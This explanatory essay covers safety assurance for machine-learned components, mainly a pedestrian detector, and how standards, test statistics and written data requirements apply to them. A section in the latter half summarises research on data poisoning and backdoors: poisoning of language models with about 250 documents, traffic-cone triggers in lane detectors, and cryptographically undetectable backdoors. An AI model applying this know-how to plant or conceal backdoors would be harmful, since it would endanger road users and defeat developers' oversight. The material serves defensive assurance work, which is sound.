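# Building data management and cybersecurity standards into the development of AI for safety-critical systems

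## Safety-critical systems, learned components and development standards

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, railway signals and chemical plant controllers. For decades, the software in these systems consisted of rules that engineers wrote by hand, and they developed methods for showing that such software is safe enough. Many newer systems also contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a camera system that detects pedestrians, because hand-written rules cope badly with the many ways a pedestrian can look in an image.

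Learned components make two older subjects, data management and cybersecurity, central to safety. The data shape how a component behaves, and anyone who can alter the data or the training can change that behaviour. Standards exist for both subjects, and a company can apply them to the finished product or to each step of building it.

### How engineers make a system safe enough

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the given context. For example, the tolerated level for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

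To get below it, engineers carry out a functional safety assessment. The National Academies list eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, development of mitigations, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification and documentation.

SMIRK, a small Swedish driver-assistance system, illustrates the early steps. It brakes when a car on a country road is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published it as open-source software with a complete assurance case for its learned component. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a "safety case" when it concerns safety.

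SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that has learned to detect pedestrians. If the network reports one, a second learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check whether the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes these checks, and always at full power. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

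Hazard analysis identifies the ways a system could hurt someone. In a workshop, the project partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. Risk assessment then grades each hazard. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, with a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Because both hazards had to be addressed, the partners wrote a requirement that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers ghost braking. Reducing one hazard can increase the other, since a detector that reports more uncertain shapes as pedestrians will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking.

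An integrity level sets how rigorously a system must be developed, based on how severe a failure would be. The general scale described by the National Academies runs from safety integrity level 1 (traffic lights at a junction, for example) to level 4 (fly-by-wire flight controls). A higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation. Carmakers use a different scale, from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262. Its levels run from A, the least stringent, to D. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management are rated QM, which is below A. *What Is Automotive Functional Safety*, an explainer from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, gives an example from each end of the range. A speedometer that shows zero from the moment the car starts could rate QM, because the driver notices at once and can drive carefully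 or call a tow truck. Brakes that fail at high speed could rate D.

Engineers draw the development sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through architecture to the design of individual parts, with implementation at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of the parts, their integration and the whole system. Each design step on the left corresponds to a test at the same level on the right, so a team that writes a requirement must also decide how to check it later. Verification establishes whether the system matches its specification, and validation establishes whether it suits its intended purpose. The V-model is also meant to catch errors early, because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found during requirements analysis. ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process.

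ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO states in the scope of the part on early design that the standard does not address nominal performance, so a camera-based detector that runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the intended function meets a situation beyond its abilities. Developers may need both analyses. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed self-driving vehicles, includes both, one for failures and one for performance limits.

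### When behaviour comes from data

SMIRK contains both written and learned software. Its radar logic is ordinary Python code, so an engineer can check how SMIRK meets the four-second requirement by finding the code that calculates the time to collision, reading it and testing it. The requirement to identify pedestrians depends on a trained network. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters together until its errors on the training images become small, and no line of code or single parameter corresponds to "recognise a person walking away from the car". Engineers therefore cannot trace this requirement to the code that fulfils it, although established safety practice relies heavily on such tracing.

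Instead of a written specification, a learned component has data; the National Academies say its specification "is a set of training examples". That set is always incomplete, because no team can collect every possible camera image. Developers have to assume that an input between known examples will get an answer between the known answers. Where the examples have a gap or an accidental pattern, developers do not control what the component learns. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The gaps are easier to see in SMIRK's data, which contain no girls because every child in the simulator's catalogue of figures is a boy.

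A dataset cannot literally be the specification, because a wrong label would then be correct by definition. To identify errors in the data, people need a written statement of what the data should contain. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) separate the specification from the data in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their method, AMLAS, comes from the University of York, and SMIRK's developers followed an earlier version of it. Developers using AMLAS first write safety requirements for the component in words and numbers, then derive data requirements, and only then produce datasets, so people can check whether the data encode the specification correctly.

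Even with good data, a learned component makes errors at a rate that would normally disqualify it. The National Academies compare 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a common expectation for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion, a gap of a factor of thirty million. The comparison is rough because the 97% comes from a 2019 model and is measured per image, whereas safety engineers usually count failures per hour of operation, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian many times. SMIRK's requirements account for this repetition. Besides 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, they require that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. But consecutive images look alike and tend to produce the same mistake, so repetition alone will not close a gap of that size. The surrounding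 system has to compensate for the remaining errors with other sensors, fault detection or a safe response when the component's output is uncertain.

Safety engineers also make the problem smaller. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, light, traffic and so on) in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's is tiny:

- a single-lane asphalt road in open country, with clear lane markings
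- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead
- no other traffic, and a car speed of at most 70 km/h
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Claims about SMIRK's safety hold only inside that domain. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told a webinar that machine-learning researchers aim for models that generalise across all environments, while safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a required performance. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports his remarks and a complaint from another member, Thomas Dietterich, that training data are often a side effect of ordinary business, with no connection to the setting where the system will run. With such data, nobody can be very confident about which conditions the component has learned to handle.

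Developers then need three separate kinds of data:

- **Training data** are the examples from which the model learns. Developers usually hold some back to compare settings during training. Machine-learning people call that portion "validation data", which has nothing to do with validation in the V-model.
- **Development test data** serve to judge candidate models. The developers see the results and may go back for another round. AMLAS uses the term "internal test data".
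- **Verification data** stay hidden from the developers and serve to check the finished model independently.

The third set, the verification data, is needed because developers learn from the second, the test data. Each time they change the model in response to a test result, the model takes in a little information about the test data, and after enough rounds a good score means less than it appears to. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own verification data. Verification data also differs in content. According to Paterson and colleagues, it need not be balanced or complete, and should lean towards realistic but hard cases, such as a partly hidden road sign in fog and poor light.

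SMIRK's developers divided eight simulated human figures among three datasets. Three business and casual figures went into the training data, two others into the development test data, and a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker into the verification data. The network therefore processes images of a child for the first time in the final check. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the figures separate because images from such a narrow domain vary so little. If the same figure had appeared in all three sets, a high score might have shown only that the network had memorised it.

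With data in the picture, the V-model gains a level. For SMIRK, the pairs look like this:

| Design step | What the developers wrote | The check paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Tests of the whole system in simulated driving |
| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians when the radar puts an object under four seconds from collision | Tests of the model on verification data |
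| Data requirement | Include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Checks of the datasets themselves |

### Laws, standards and guidance

Of the documents that apply to this work, only laws and regulations are binding in themselves. A standard is a voluntary document in which interested parties have agreed on requirements, test methods or good practice. It binds a company only when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires compliance. Standards bodies publish a technical specification instead of a standard when the subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. Guidance, such as AMLAS, recommends a way of working but leaves developers free to choose another.

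The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are, despite their name, regulations that carmakers have to obey. In the European Union, regulations set "essential requirements" and harmonised standards spell out how to meet them. For learned components in safety functions, the National Academies point to two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. TR 5469, from 2024, is a technical report that describes the issues and sets no requirements. TS 22440, still a draft when the National Academies committee wrote, is a technical specification meant to set requirements across sectors. Sectors vary a good deal in how far they have turned any of this into obligations. Most ISO and IEC standards are available only for purchase, so outsiders often know them through official previews, regulators' texts and published use cases.

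A data management standard regulates how an organisation specifies, collects, labels, checks, stores and changes its data, and what records it keeps of this work. A cybersecurity standard regulates how an organisation identifies what an attacker could do to a system, and how it prevents, detects and repairs the damage.

Safety standards are not designed to protect against deliberate attacks. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity, but its subject remains malfunction. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, which is why Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority and left it out of their assurance case. That omission is reasonable for a simulator but would be unsafe for a real car, because anyone who could alter the training images undetected could change what the car brakes for, and the safety analysis would still rely on those images.

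### Embedding and inspection at the end

An embedded standard sets requirements for each development step, and a team must show evidence that it has met them before starting the next step. Under an embedded data management standard, a team developing a pedestrian detector has its data requirements reviewed before it collects images, and checks the images against those requirements before training on them. The alternative is inspection at the end, where the team builds the detector however it likes and an assessor then examines the product and its paperwork. This is simpler to organise, but it relies heavily on tests of the finished model, which can sample only a small part of what the model will encounter.

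ISO 26262 distinguishes an audit, which examines whether a process meets its objectives, from an assessment, which examines whether a characteristic of the product achieves the objectives of the standard. (The National Academies use "functional safety assessment" more broadly, for their whole eight-step procedure.) Building standards into development requires repeated audits and assessments. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, likewise describes testing, evaluation, verification and validation as activities that typically run throughout development.

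According to the National Academies, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally becomes involved early in the development of a safety system, whereas the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration more often becomes involved near the end. A carmaker can still build a standard into development before the regulator is involved, but it has to enforce that standard itself.

A team that embeds standards in development may have to repeat steps. Paterson and colleagues intend their assurance work to run in parallel with development, and a poor result at one stage may send developers back to an earlier one. If verification shows that a detector fails in fog, the team may have to rewrite its requirements, gather more foggy images and train again. Developers therefore freeze a baseline, an identified set of data, code, settings and model against which they track later changes.

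SMIRK falls somewhere between the two approaches. Its developers wrote data requirements and held formal reviews of both the system requirements and the data specification, with reviewers from all the partner organisations. But they held those reviews only after a minimal version of SMIRK was working, and froze the two documents afterwards. A late correction takes little work in a research demonstrator with script-generated images, but in a product, a flaw in the data requirements found at that point could mean new recordings, new labels and another round of training.

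## Why testing the finished model is not enough

How a company builds its detector matters, even if it plans to test the finished product. The first reason is that relying on testing alone would take too many tests.

### How many clean tests it takes

A pedestrian detector that passes all of n tests may still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

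To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the same claim takes about 47,000 tests. If the team then retrains the detector, the count starts again, because the retrained detector is a different one. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study of what evidence should justify trust in software, treats any modified system as a new system for this reason.

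A carmaker could manage 30,000 tests, but aviation would need far more because regulators use a limit of about one occurrence per billion flight-hours for each failure condition that could destroy an aircraft. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains how such a limit could be derived. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each condition can occur at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 300 times the fleet's total flying hours.

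These counts are also valid only if the tests are independent, and camera images usually aren't. At 30 images a second, 30,000 images are less than 17 minutes of video. A common correction for clustered samples divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per clip and ρ measures how alike the results within a clip are. For example, if the 30,000 images come from 1,000 clips of 30 images each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to roughly 1,900 independent images, and the bound is about 1 in 650 instead of 1 in 10,000. Counting encounters with pedestrians is safer than counting images, but encounters on the same street on the same afternoon can also resemble each other.

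The tests must also be representative, which means they must include each situation about as often as it occurs in real use. Suppose that 1% of 30,000 clean tests took place in fog. With only 300 such tests, the bound on the failure rate in fog is 1 in 100. If the company then sells the car in a region where a fifth of all driving is in fog, the detector could fail in 1 of every 500 encounters there, even though it passed every test. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a learned component's performance separately for each situation. The data would come from "shadow mode", in which the component runs in real vehicles without influencing them.

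Even a long record of real use can mislead when conditions change. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software worked reliably, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the assumptions built into it about its operating conditions no longer held, and it failed catastrophically.

Representative tests are also not the best for finding faults. Paterson and colleagues recommend verification data that lean towards hard cases, which expose weaknesses well. But if the cases are not a random sample of ordinary driving, the 3/n bound does not apply to it. A team that wants both to find faults and to estimate how often they occur needs two sets of tests.

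### Errors that test data share with training data

More tests help only if they include the situation in which the component fails. SMIRK's simulator has no girls, so neither do its training or verification data. It is unknown whether its network would overlook a girl, and testing it on more images from the same simulator would not answer that. Testing can miss learned shortcuts for the same reason. If photographs of bears have snow in the background in both the training and test data, a network that relies on snow to recognize bears gets a better score for it.

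The National Academies note that developers can design training data to break up such a correlation if they anticipate it. Otherwise they can use methods that show which parts of an image influenced an output, but these take a lot of human labour. A separate team that collects its own verification data will catch some gaps. It won't catch the ones that both teams inherit from the same simulator or the same incomplete description of the road. (Copies of training images that slip into the verification data inflate scores too, but that is a failure of dataset control.)

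Ordinary software has a version of this problem. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were compressed, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots. The software met its specification and would have passed a test derived from it, because the mistake was in the specification itself.

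Warsaw was not unusual. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites a compendium of computer-related incidents with commercial aircraft, in most of which the software correctly carried out requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance. One exception occurred in 2005, when a software error let a unit on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 accept data from a failed accelerometer, and the aircraft made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the testers had not considered all possible input conditions.

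Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but the National Academies judged in 2025 that methods for proving properties of neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. Most such proofs also concern small, precisely defined changes to an image, and a change in the weather is hard to define that way.

The remaining option is to check the data against written data requirements, preferably before training. The people who write the requirements can also forget to include girls, but an outsider can spot a missing line in a two-page list much more easily than a missing kind of person in 100,000 images.

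### Triggers that tests rarely meet

The failures described so far were accidental. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a model that detects people could fail to report anyone wearing a jacket with a particular pattern.

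If the trigger occurs in a share q of inputs, N independent tests include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For the 30,000 tests from before, and illustrative values of q, this gives:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 30,000 tests include it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03% |

The first row again applies the rule of three. A team would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million trigger.

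A backdoor is much worse than a rare accidental failure because the attacker chooses how often its trigger appears. An accidental failure that occurs once in a million encounters in testing should occur about that often on the road. But a trigger can be absent from every test and then appear on the road whenever the attacker wants, so a low failure rate in testing does not limit the harm a backdoor can do.

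Even if the test images include an attacker's trigger, testing may not reveal the attack. A detector that only just met SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement would make about 2,100 errors in 30,000 images, and testers would have no reason to single out the one the attacker had planned.

### Poisoning experiments

An attacker who needed to control a tenth of the training data would rarely succeed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data an attack on a language model needs. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount.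 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was intended to be harmless, with the model producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured how much less predictable the models' text became when the phrase was present, on a scale where a rise of 50 meant noticeable degradation. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

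More clean text did not dilute the poison, though most people would have expected it to. One possible reason is that larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues also found that a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive an entire realistic training process.

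The figure of 250 may not apply to a pedestrian detector, because the experiments used only text and fairly simple behaviours. A vision system typically learns from a smaller, labelled collection, passes over it many times, and has to recognise a trigger from different angles and in different light, so the number could be higher or lower. The result still gives developers of vision systems a reason to ask how many examples an outsider could insert, rather than assume that a small percentage is safe.

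There is less direct evidence on perception. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports an attack that poisoned the training data of lane-detection systems, using triggers that look ordinary on a road, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud. In four driving scenarios, the cone consistently caused the intended errors, even when the background and lighting changed and when people and vehicles partly blocked the view. The tests covered few scenarios, and a lane-detection error need not cause a crash if other parts of the car compensate, but they used real objects on real roads.

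Object detectors such as SMIRK's are harder to attack because they must both identify and locate objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on such attacks as still at an early stage and notes that many earlier attacks needed edited images, which limits their use in the real world. *DETOUR* (2026) summarises a physical attack that made detectors report objects that weren't there or overlook ones that were. For SMIRK, these errors would mean ghost braking and missed pedestrians. *DETOUR* also describes an attack that leaves every label correct, so a reviewer who checks only the labels would find nothing wrong.

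### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Cleverer tests would do no better than random ones when the attacker is whoever trains the model, such as an outside company that a bank hires to build a loan classifier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the output. Otherwise the classifier works as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The theorem covers every training procedure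 and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but most of modern cryptography relies on it.

The guarantee holds against people who only feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs. Someone who inspects the network itself might notice the signature checker, which is not hidden. A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who inspect the network. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the network's weights. Telling the result from an honestly trained model would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Unlike with the signature version, however, anyone who sees one triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on others.

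Researchers still dispute how far this applies in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that the second construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike the networks that companies deploy. Other researchers extended the idea to arbitrary networks with a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls those constructions far from practical.

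*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer to real systems, with a backdoor for modern image classifiers. On blood-cell images, the trigger made a backdoored network mistake one cell type for another in 96% of cases, compared with 19% for a clean network. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at 98%. On everyday photographs, that accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. A buyer would probably not notice the drop, because they would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

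Attackers who can only supply data are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if it enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which ordinary testing rarely turns up.

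*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can provably reduce or remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, but only for problems whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. It is doubtful that the correct answers to "is there a pedestrian in this image?" have such a structure.

A theorem cannot establish how likely a trainer is to be dishonest in practice. But a company that takes the possibility seriously needs evidence from the training itself of who ran it, which data and code they used, and where the random numbers came from. Nobody can reliably reconstruct those facts from the finished model.

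### The case against trusting process

The National Research Council found no established general correlation between process and dependability in software, so a company's use of a good development standard does not show that its product is safe. Factory inspectors can judge a process from a sample of items and trust the rest because the process makes the same item repeatedly, but software engineers rarely make the same thing twice. Even organisations with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software, the Council said. Some certification schemes imply that the procedures for their highest integrity level bring the failure rate below one in a billion hours, but the Council saw no scientific basis for this.

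Practitioners had complained about this before. The National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) records the opinion that "process properties are not predictive of product properties". Rushby's slides, *Scientific Certification*, sum up the logic of integrity levels as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

Aviation is the best test case because its software guideline, DO-178B, has a record going back to 1992. It sets 66 objectives for the most critical software (Level A), 65 for Level B, and fewer below that. Daniels found no public data on whether any of these objectives work. He cites an analysis of aircraft code that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B, but the two levels differ by only one objective, so a large difference would have been surprising.

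Still, aircraft software had an excellent record. When Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, in 2018 and 2019. They resemble the Warsaw accident more than crashes caused by coding errors, because the software did what its designers had specified, acting on readings from a single faulty sensor.

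Rushby thinks DO-178B probably works, but offers several explanations that are hard to separate. The industry investigates every accident and revises its rules. Aircraft change slowly, and few companies build their systems. Regulator-approved engineers review the software at set points during development. A young company building learned components may have none of these advantages, and adopting a similar standard would not provide them. Daniels is more cautious, warning that as long as nobody knows which of the standard's objectives matter, a company that drops some to save money may drop the wrong ones. He proposed having teams verify the same open-source software to different levels and count the defects each team finds.

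The National Research Council wanted developers to state exactly what they claim about a system and to support the claim with tests and analysis. It was not arguing for inspection at the end, however, and said that such evidence is usually too expensive to produce once development is over. In its view, a rigorous process preserves the evidence, for example by showing that the software a customer receives is the software that the developers tested. It also warned that excessive documentation can do harm, because hardly anyone reads it and it distracts from more important matters.

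*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical basis of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. It cites the safety researcher Koopman, who holds that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic. This objection seems too strong if applied to every learned component. As *CUBICS* points out, companies rarely have complete statistics for a whole system, and existing safety cases combine numbers for some components with reasoning about the rest.

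### What each kind of evidence can carry

Rushby's *Explaining Certification* suggests that no amount of failure-free operation can confirm that software is perfect, so an assessor needs some confidence in it before testing begins. Perhaps the work done during development supplies that confidence.

Suppose a component may contain a fault that shows up in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, and it passes 3,000 independent tests. If the assessor put the probability of the fault at 50% beforehand, the tests lower it to about 5%. If checks during development had already lowered it to 5%, the same tests reduce it to about 0.3%. But if the fault shows up only with a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, the tests leave the starting estimates of 50% and 5% almost unchanged, so almost all confidence that the fault is absent has to come from development.

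This reasoning works only for specific faults. Nobody can start from the belief that a pedestrian detector makes no errors, because all detectors make some, but an assessor can reasonably believe that nobody altered the images after the review if a record shows it. A certificate that the company has a procedure for protecting images supports that belief much less.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
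|---|---|---|
| Clean tests on independent, representative inputs | An upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of ordinary failures | Much rarer failures, situations missing from the tests, triggers |
| Tests chosen for their difficulty | That particular weaknesses exist, or did not show up | How often failures will occur in use |
| Checks of datasets against written requirements | That the data contain the conditions someone thought to list | Conditions that nobody listed |
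| Records of the data, code and random numbers used in training | That the model came from the material that reviewers examined | Whether that material was any good |
| Proof that the company followed a process | That the records above deserve some trust | The product's failure rate |

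## Turning hazards and operating conditions into data requirements

Checking a dataset against written requirements helps only if the requirements are right. A reviewer should be able to trace each requirement to an identified hazard. For example, a dataset might be required to include pedestrians on unlit roads because a detector that fails there could kill someone.

For cars, the main guide to this work is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The process starts from the results of hazard analysis done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers then derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose a technology and a design, deal with the data, and verify and validate the system. In the data step, they analyse how gaps or errors in a dataset could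 make the system violate a safety requirement, and write data requirements to prevent or offset those problems. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible for such a wide range of uses, so each project has to set its own numbers and argue that they are good enough.

### From a missed pedestrian to a miss rate per image

If the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, a first step is to convert a tolerable accident rate into a tolerable rate of detector errors. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, an example for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) shows how to do this for a stop-sign detector. The safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by how many stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.

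For example, if the analysis allows one missed pedestrian per million miles, and 5,000 pedestrians step into the car's path over that distance, the detector may miss at most 1 in 5,000.

That is still a limit per pedestrian, whereas developers train and test a network on single images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes this conversion for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. His limit is also 1 missed sign in 5,000, which is fairly lenient because the pilots are looking out for the sign too. The camera delivers 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses a sign when the network fails on 7 or more images. If p is the chance of failing on one image, then

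P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12.

This stays below 1 in 5,000 if p is below about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. The same calculation would turn the limit for pedestrians into a requirement on a pedestrian detector.

The formula assumes that misses on different images are independent, which they usually aren't. In the extreme case, where the network finds a given pedestrian either in every image or in none, a 10% miss rate per image means missing 10% of pedestrians, which is 500 times the limit. So a team that uses this method also needs to measure how often the network misses the same pedestrian in several images in a row.

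Hawkins derives similar requirements for stop signs. The detector has to find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, a distance that depends on the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. It also has to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A separate requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may get hit from behind.

Hawkins then combines all three safety requirements into one machine-learning requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs. A detector can miss more signs and still reach 0.90 if it raises fewer false alarms, so Hawkins expects developers to justify why the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Adding a separate limit on missed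 signs would be safer.

The detector also has to achieve this score across a list of conditions. Hawkins's simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The list connects the safety requirements to the data, because the dataset has to include the conditions in which the detector must work.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

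The York method, AMLAS, sorts data requirements by four properties, which Hawkins also uses. The table gives an example of each for a pedestrian detector. The first three examples are adapted from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and the last is illustrative.

| Property | What it concerns | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the setting of use | Every image shows the road from the camera position used on the car |
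| Completeness | Whether the data cover the listed conditions | Images come from all times of day, including country roads lit only by headlights |
| Accuracy | Whether the data and labels are correct | Labels record each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway |
| Balance | How the examples are distributed | Children appear in at least a fifth of the images with pedestrians |

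A detector can't locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres if one labeller marks the feet and another the middle of the body. The method used to settle labels can also affect accuracy. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

A dataset with equal numbers of each class can still be unbalanced in other ways. DeepMind trained its model for predicting acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6% of patients were men, although doctors would use the model for women too. A requirement on the share of women in the data would have exposed this imbalance before training.

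Hawkins's example applies the four properties to real data. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and show 43 types of sign. For relevance, the developers compare the camera that took the images with the one on the car, and remove images of signs that don't exist in Britain. For accuracy, they train the labellers and check random samples of their work. For balance, they merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard some of the many images of speed-limit signs.

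Some of these fixes are only partial. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, so the data still does not meet the requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Merging the wildlife signs is harmless only if the car should react to all of them the same way.

The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet because it covers every viable combination of the listed conditions, up to 1,728 in total (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). If the 52,000 images were divided equally among 43 signs, about 1,200 would show stop signs, fewer than one per combination. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. These images nominally fill the gaps, but a detector might learn the look of generated rain instead of real rain. Hawkins has people check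 random samples of the generated images, which will catch obvious mistakes but may miss subtle ones.

### Measures for the four properties

Each property needs a measure and a threshold, because a reviewer can't check a requirement like "sufficiently balanced". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 2* (2024), known as ISO/IEC 5259-2, covers measures for 23 characteristics of data. These characteristics include all four AMLAS properties, as well as diversity, representativeness and similarity. An annex covers designing and documenting new measures. The formulas below are common versions and may differ from the standard's, which are in the paid text.

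As an example, suppose the operational design domain lists 4 light levels, 5 weather types, 3 road types and 4 pedestrian types. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. Completeness can then be the share of them with enough examples:

coverage = combinations with at least k examples ÷ combinations required.

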